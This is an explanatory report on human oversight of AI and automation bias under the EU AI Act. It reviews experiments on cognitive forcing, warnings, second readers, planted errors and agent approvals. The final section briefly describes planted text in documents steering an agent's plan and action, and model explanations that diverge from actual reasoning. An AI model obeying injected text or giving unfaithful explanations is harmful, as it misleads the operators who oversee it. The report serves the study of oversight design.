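Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat the duty to enable awareness of automation bias as only a duty to notify. They argue that because oversight has to be effective, providers should take measures that make that bias less likely. On that reading, a heatmap would count towards compliance only if the provider could show that people oversee the system better with it.

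Article 14 of the law awkwardly places the duty on providers, even though the organisation using the system controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. Enforcement will be difficult because a single decision rarely proves that someone was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps for signs of inattention.

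They also see a risk that a provider may prefer a design that makes people reject too many outputs, because Article 14 names overreliance but not underreliance. The organisation using the system would then lose the benefit of the correct outputs that were rejected, and the people affected by its decisions could suffer too.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Public authorities often show officials the AI's assessment first and ask them to confirm or change it, so officials never have to form a view of their own. RisCanvi, which estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, works this way. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. Many of the agreements may concern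 low-risk prisoners, so the figures do not show how many mistakes officials accepted.

An organisation could instead ask operators to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they can accept an answer. The analysis covered 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. With the forcing designs, people either judged first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked to see it. They got the same kind of explanation that people in the comparison conditions saw immediately.

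| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

(The row for "AI right" follows from the other two and is approximate.)

When the AI was wrong, forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, a gain of 19 percentage points, but people without any AI still did much better. When the AI was right, forcing seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed. With these effects, forcing reduces the number of mistakes only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If accepting a wrong output is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, forcing helps once the AI is wrong more than about 2.6% of the time.

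The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that judging first works better than a simple delay. But a 30-second delay could lengthen reviews by more than half, since the fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study spent 51 seconds on each payment when they saw only the score. People also found the forcing designs more complex.

Agudo and colleagues tested only whether it helps to judge a case before seeing the AI's assessment. They asked 150 people to read witness statements and rate a defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The supposed AI assessed the first two cases correctly and contradicted the witnesses in the third. In the third case, 66% of the people who judged first gave the rating the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who saw the AI's assessment first.

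Most of that advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% of them then chose the right rating, compared with 34% of those who saw the assessment first, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.256). Few people in either group accepted the wrong assessment outright (25 of 150), so many must have settled for "medium".

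A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer statements, also found that the AI's errors affected judgement. When the witnesses suggested innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had already seen it.

Experts also move towards the AI after judging alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment, saw an AI's advice and then assessed the case again. A common measure of the advice's influence is

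$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{AI's answer}-\text{first answer}}$$

On a scale from 0 (the expert ignored the advice) to 1 (the expert adopted it), the average was 0.51. For example, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the AI's estimate of 60% would settle on about 40%. Experts moved towards the advice whether it would improve their answer or make it worse, and the effect appeared stronger under time pressure.

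These results suggest that the operator's first judgement is more useful as a separate record than as preparation for reviewing the AI's output. If the two conflict, software could send the case to a colleague instead of asking the same operator to reconsider. The drawback would be many referrals of correct outputs. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, only 35% of people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment got both of the cases with correct AI assessments right, compared with 63% of those who saw the assessment first.

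*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a broader objection to cognitive forcing, which delays the AI's recommendation. The explanation still covers only that recommendation, so people get no useful information about the other options. An operator who doubts the label "Shetland sheepdog" would need to know the evidence for "collie".

Another way to make people think is to show them only part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. People can check answers to both kinds of task directly, so the result fits the argument that explanations help when they make checking easier. There is little reason to withhold part of an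 explanation that does this.

### Confidence scores, flags and warnings

The simplest alternative to explanations is to show only the output and its confidence score. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, no explanation was clearly better than that display at helping people reject adversarial images. But the display offers little protection when a manipulated output has high confidence.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which prominently featured explanations or information about uncertainty. These features helped people understand or diagnose cases in 38 of the 53 studies, but some formats increased mental effort or led to overreliance in 22. Some studies found both. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a confidence display is safe just because it is simple.

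The AI could also describe something in the case without recommending a decision. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. Recommendations from a biased model led both groups to choose the police more often when the person in crisis was an African-American or Muslim man. When the same kind of advice appeared as a descriptive flag instead, their decisions stayed unbiased.

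This result is encouraging and comes from a large experiment that included professionals. But the model in the experiment had a consistent prejudice, and a flag is still an AI output that someone could manipulate. People who aren't swayed by bad advice may also benefit less from good advice, so an organisation would have to measure both effects.

Warnings are the most direct way to keep people aware of automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by Vicente and Matute, reports three experiments with medical tasks in which warnings reduced a biased AI's influence on people's decisions. Telling people how often the AI was wrong seems to have worked better than telling them how often it was right, although the two figures carry the same information. A provider could switch to giving the error rate at almost no cost, but the effect may be smaller on operators who have seen the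 same warning every day for a year.

### Second readers and automatic referral

The AI Act already requires a second person to check matches from systems that identify people remotely by biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must each verify a match before an organisation acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

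How much a second reader adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that each operator rejects 60% of manipulated outputs and 10% of correct ones, and that one rejection is enough to stop an output. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, of which ten are manipulated, the expected results are:

| | Manipulated outputs stopped | Correct outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 6.0 of 10 | 99 of 990 |
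| Two operators, independent | 8.4 of 10 | 188 of 990 |
| Two operators, decisions correlated at 0.5 | 7.2 of 10 | 144 of 990 |

Even at best, the second operator stops two or three more manipulated outputs, but also raises about 90 more false alarms and has to spend time on most outputs. Two people who look at the same persuasive heatmap probably tend to miss the same errors. The second operator is likely to be more independent if they judge the case without seeing the AI's output. An AI can also be the second reader. Strong and colleagues mention a study in which AI support for detecting bleeding in the skull worked best in this role, alongside the radiologist.

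A second review of every case is often too expensive, so software could refer only unusual inputs to a specialist. If the software relies on the model's confidence, it will miss manipulated inputs that produce high confidence. It needs a different test, such as whether the input resembles the model's training data. Suppose that ten of 10,000 inputs are manipulated, and that the test flags eight of those and 2% of the rest. The specialist then receives about 208 cases, of which eight, or nearly 4%, are manipulated, compared with 0.1% of all inputs. The specialist has fewer cases to review, and people are less likely to miss errors when errors are more common.

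The figures are invented. Two manipulated inputs would still go to operators, who may assume the test has cleared those inputs. Strong and colleagues also found reports that frequent false alarms added to clinicians' work and disrupted it.

Some researchers want to divide the work more fully. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* describes a proposal to give AI and radiologists separate responsibilities. One version would divide cases between them. The proposal has no results yet. In the Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar, one of its proponents, calls for pilot programmes and open reporting of their results.

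### Training and planted errors

Training presumably works best when people find out which wrong outputs they accepted. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study seemed to benefit from such feedback. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) gave clinicians feedback on how well they diagnosed prostate cancer from MRI scans. In the first round, they diagnosed each case alone and then again with an AI's prediction. Before the second round, they learned how accurate they, the AI and the two together had been. But in the second round they also saw the AI's prediction immediately, so comparing the two rounds cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing the prediction earlier.

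Operators rarely get feedback at work because nobody knows which outputs were wrong. An organisation can create cases with known answers by attaching wrong outputs to past cases, mixing them into the normal stream and removing them before any decision takes effect. This gives operators feedback and shows how often they reject wrong outputs, which a survey of trust cannot measure. It would also provide repeated observations, which, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, a single disputed decision cannot.

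Measuring one operator's rejection rate precisely takes a long time. An operator who rejects 24 of 40 planted errors has a rate of 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. At 51 seconds each, those 40 cases take 34 minutes. A team that rejects 60% of 400 planted errors has an interval of roughly 55% to 65%, or somewhat wider if some operators are consistently more suspicious than others. The organisation also needs to include outputs known to be right, since an operator who rejects everything would get a perfect score on planted errors.

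The evidence for planted errors comes mostly from laboratories. Agudo and colleagues, for instance, controlled when their fictitious AI was wrong, but their participants were not doing a job. At work, planted errors would make AI mistakes more common and might keep operators alert. If so, the measured rate would overstate how often operators catch errors when none are planted. Planted errors also test only the manipulations that somebody thought to plant.

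Every measure that makes people work harder has drawbacks. For example, the targeted bonus that Holstein and colleagues tested reduced the number of photographs people completed in five minutes from 25.4 to 23.6. It also cut acceptance from 73% to 52% on the photographs where the AI was usually better than people. Accuracy on those photographs still rose, so lower acceptance does not always mean worse decisions.

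### One output or many

Interpretability is the study of how models arrive at their outputs, and its methods are used both to check individual outputs and to audit models for faults. An operator checking one output may have only a few seconds to decide whether it is right. An auditor can spend weeks on hundreds of outputs, choose and alter the inputs, and compare the model with another one.

Suppose a sound model produces an odd heatmap for 5% of its outputs and a model that relies on hospital tags does so for 15%. An auditor who looks at 200 outputs would expect 10 odd heatmaps from the sound model and 30 from the faulty one. If the auditor calls a model faulty when at least 18 heatmaps are odd, the auditor will be wrong about 1% of the time for either model.

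An operator sees only one of those 200 heatmaps. If one model in ten is faulty, a single odd heatmap raises the chance that the operator's model is faulty from 10% to 25%. But the operator needs to know whether the current output is wrong, and a faulty model can still be right about the patient on the screen. In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, the gendered words were a sign that the model was dubious, but they didn't show which of its answers were wrong.

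Evidence that heatmaps help auditors doesn't show that they help operators. Auditors succeed by combining many weak clues, and an operator has only one of them. Auditors can also look for a particular fault, which helps because heatmaps don't reliably reveal a fault that nobody suspects, as Adebayo and colleagues found. For the same reasons, poor results with operators are not an argument against using interpretability in audits.

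An audit can still help operators indirectly, without requiring them to interpret heatmaps. If the auditor finds that a model relies on hospital tags, the provider can retrain it, or software can refer every X-ray with a tag to a specialist. Operators can also learn about the specific fault, so they know what to check for.

### Language models and agents

Results from heatmaps do not transfer directly to language models, where the explanation is usually text, or to agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and whose operators may have to approve a plan or an action instead of a label. People can read and question a written plan in a way they cannot with a coloured patch, but a plan can also be long, fluent and wrong.

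Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether questions about a plan make people more careful. Their 214 participants did writing tasks, such as analyzing a set of product reviews, with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions.

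Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Adding the what-if questions did not help further and may have done harm. People still thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so their preferences were a poor guide to what worked, as they were for the doctors who favoured written reasons.

One likely reason for the result is that people can compare an assumption with the original request. If the plan assumes that only recent reviews matter, the user can check the task to see whether that is true. But these were writing tasks, and users could read the whole draft before accepting it. Someone who approves an agent's payment or deletion may be unable to undo it, and may face dozens of such requests in a day.

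*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about protecting people from manipulative AI conversations, cites two related earlier studies. In one, people became better at checking and steering a data analysis when the AI broke it into subgoals and assumptions they could edit. In the other, people judged information better when the AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation. *AI Watchdog* also notes that, as far as its authors know, nobody had tested cognitive forcing against manipulation in longer conversations with an AI.

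For an agent, it is probably most useful to show the effect of the action. Suppose an agent working on a customer database asks permission to delete duplicate records. The explanation "These entries are redundant" sounds plausible whether or not the agent has chosen the right entries. A list of the records it would delete, beside the ones it would keep, lets the operator check. Such a list is closer to the route drawn through a maze than to a heatmap, though a list of 10,000 records would again be too long to read.

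Manipulation makes the written reason even less useful. If someone has planted misleading text in a document the agent reads, the agent's plan, reason and action may all follow from that text and agree with one another. To notice, the operator would have to compare the action with the original request or with a source the agent did not supply. That takes time, so an organisation might require approval only for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse, and accept that some smaller errors will get through.

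Longer explanations will not necessarily solve the problem, because what a model writes may not reflect how it reached its decision. An auditor can measure how often a model's explanations diverge from its actions across many tasks. An operator reviewing a single request cannot tell whether the explanation includes the reasoning that mattered, so the operator has to judge the action itself.
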